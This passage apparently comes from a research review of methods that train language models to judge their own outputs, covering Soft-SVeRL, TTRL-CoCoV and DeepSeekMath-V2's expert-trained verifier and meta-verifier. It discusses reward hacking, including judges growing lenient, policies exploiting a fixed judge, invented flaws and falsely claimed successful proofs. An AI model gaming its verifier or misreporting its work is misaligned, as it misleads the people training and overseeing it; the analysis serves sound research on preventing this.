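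Soft-SVeRL adds three safeguards. First, the policy votes several times on each item, and the item passes only if at least 75% of the votes are "yes", which means all three of three or six of eight. Second, the policy also trains as a judge, partly on examples with known labels and partly on its own recent responses. An item from a recent response gets the label "satisfied" if it passes and "not satisfied" if no more than 37.5% of its votes are "yes". Training leaves out items in between. Third, a penalty discourages "yes" votes on responses that failed at least one item. The combined objective is

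$$\mathcal{J}=\mathcal{J}_{\text{gen}}+\lambda_v\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{ver}}-\lambda_p\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{part}}$$

where the three terms are the reward for responses, the reward for correct verdicts on labeled items, and the rate of "yes" votes on failed responses. The weights λ_v and λ_p set the strength of the last two.

The penalty is crude because it also applies to correct votes. If a response has three bullet points about Paris but uses the forbidden word "travel", the judge is penalized for correctly voting "yes" on the first two requirements. That may be why a smaller penalty worked better. The penalty also disappears once the judge accepts every item, because no response then counts as failed. Only the examples with known labels can then correct the judge.

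| Training of Command R7B as its own judge, 100 steps | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.89% |
| Labeled examples, 3 votes, λ_p = 0.5 | 74.77% |
| Labeled examples, 3 votes, λ_p = 0.1 | 75.56% |
| Labeled examples and recent responses, 3 votes | 76.27% |
| Labeled examples and recent responses, 8 votes | 77.02% |

The best version gained 3.1 points, much less than the policy gained from a stronger judge. These runs lasted only 100 steps, while the collapse took place over 400, so it is unclear whether the safeguards prevent collapse or only delay it. The stable version is also not label-free, because the judge needs labeled examples even though the policy needs no reference answers.

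### Checking only where the vote is weak

As described earlier, *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* found that a model's checks beat its votes mainly when agreement is low. Li and colleagues turn this finding into a training method, TTRL-CoCoV, which uses one model both to answer and to judge. The judge's role depends on the share of rollouts that agree on the most common answer.

When agreement is low, the judge examines each of the most common answers several times and selects the pseudo-label. If it accepts none of them, the method skips the problem. When agreement is moderate, the method uses the majority answer as the pseudo-label without a check. When agreement is high, the method uses the majority answer as the pseudo-label and also trains the judge on it as an example of a correct answer.

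In the earlier group of eight rollouts, five end in 12 and three end in the right answer, 15. If the method counts this as low agreement, the judge can correct the vote by rejecting 12 and accepting 15. But if seven of the eight end in 12, the method treats the vote as reliable and trains the judge to accept 12. The policy's confident error then carries over into its verdicts as a judge, and it becomes less able to catch the same mistake on harder problems.

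Li and colleagues also reward variety on problems with high agreement. They noticed that the lengths of a model's responses became more uniform before its accuracy stalled. A rollout that matches the pseudo-label therefore gets a bonus if its length differs from the average for such rollouts:

$$R_{\text{div}}=0.05\times\min\left(\frac{|l-\mu|}{\sigma},\,2\right)$$

Here l is the rollout's length, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation. A rollout two standard deviations from the mean gets the maximum bonus of 0.1. The bonus is the same whether the extra length contains a different approach or only more words.

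Across six benchmarks, the method beat TTRL by an average of 9.8 points with one attempt and 18.7 points with 16. It also beat GRPO with gold labels by up to 5 points on some benchmarks. The method also changes the advantage formula, adds the length bonus and trains in two stages, so this result does not show that the model's labels were better than gold ones.

### A judge that experts trained

Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose are harder for a model to judge, because one gap can invalidate a long argument and checking a final answer would not reveal it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that when their model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate judge easily found flaws.

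They therefore trained a judge on human grades. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. A rigorous proof scored 1, a mostly sound one 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. If the mathematician's score is s and the judge's is s′, the judge's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, provided the judge's output follows the required format.

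Under this reward, a judge can get the full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score even if it invents the flaw. To prevent this, the researchers had mathematicians grade the judge's written reports too, and trained a *meta-verifier* on those grades to check whether the reported flaws were real. Multiplying the judge's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the reports' average quality, as measured by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96. Because the judge was trained to raise that same score, part of the rise could come from learning to write reports that the meta-verifier scores highly, whether or not the flaws are real.

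The judge then rewards the proof writer, which must also assess its own work. Let R_Y be the judge's score for the proof, and let R_Z measure the self-assessment by multiplying its closeness to the judge's score by its quality as a report. The total is

$$R=0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,R_Z$$

With full marks for the quality of honest self-assessments, the possible rewards include:

| Judge's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Total reward |
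|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The policy gets more reward for admitting that its proof failed than for falsely claiming success, but much less than for a sound proof. It thus learns to check its own proofs, while a separate model judges whether each check was right. Because the policy loses reward when it accepts its own bad proofs, this avoids the direct route to a collapse in which it approves every proof.

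As the writer improves, its errors become harder to find, so the judge needs new training data. In the last two rounds, Shao and colleagues labeled this data without people. The judge analyzes each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks any flaws the judge reports. If enough analyses support the same low score, the proof gets that score. If the meta-verifier confirms none of the reported flaws, the proof gets a 1. The researchers say these labels agreed well with expert judgments but give no figure.

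Repeated analysis helps with flaws that the judge sometimes detects. If one analysis finds a particular flaw 5% of the time, 64 independent analyses will find it at least once 96% of the time. If the judge never detects that kind of flaw, the system will label the proof correct however many analyses it runs. Majority voting has the same limit, although the initial expert grades should make such blind spots rarer here.

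Human graders also checked the final results. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. The same final model wrote and judged these proofs, with 64 analyses per proof and up to 16 rounds of revision. It had learned to do both from the expert-trained judge.

He et al. cite DeepSeekMath-V2, by Shao et al., as support for self-verification without ground-truth labels, while noting that the implementation differs. DeepSeekMath-V2 needed no reference proofs for its problems, but its judge needed two sets of expert grades, one for proofs and one for reports. Shao et al. do not say how many of either the experts graded, so the cost is hard to compare with that of ordinary labels.

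### Which conditions made the verdicts useful

The difficulty of the check seems to matter more than whether the judge is frozen. On Countdown, both a changing judge and a frozen one improved the policy when the prompt was explicit enough. On instruction following, a frozen judge did not improve the policy, and a changing one made it worse. These experiments used different models as well as different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

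The evidence that a capable judge helps is cleaner, because Dash and colleagues changed only the judge and kept the policy and checklists the same. As the judge, GPT-OSS-20B did far better than the starting policy. GPT-OSS-120B did better still, with an IFEval score of 84.0% after 200 steps, compared with 87.2% for a program that checked the actual requirements. GPT-4o's success with integrals suggests the judge needs to be good at checking rather than solving.

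Separating the judge from the policy keeps the reward from rising just because the judge has become more lenient. The policy can still find answers that a fixed judge wrongly accepts, as happened with three of the four Countdown prompts. A frozen judge can also fall behind an improving policy. Shao and colleagues address this by alternating between training the judge and training the writer, so the judge can improve without the writer's reward directly changing it. Their method still depends on the labels used to update the judge, which initially came from human experts.
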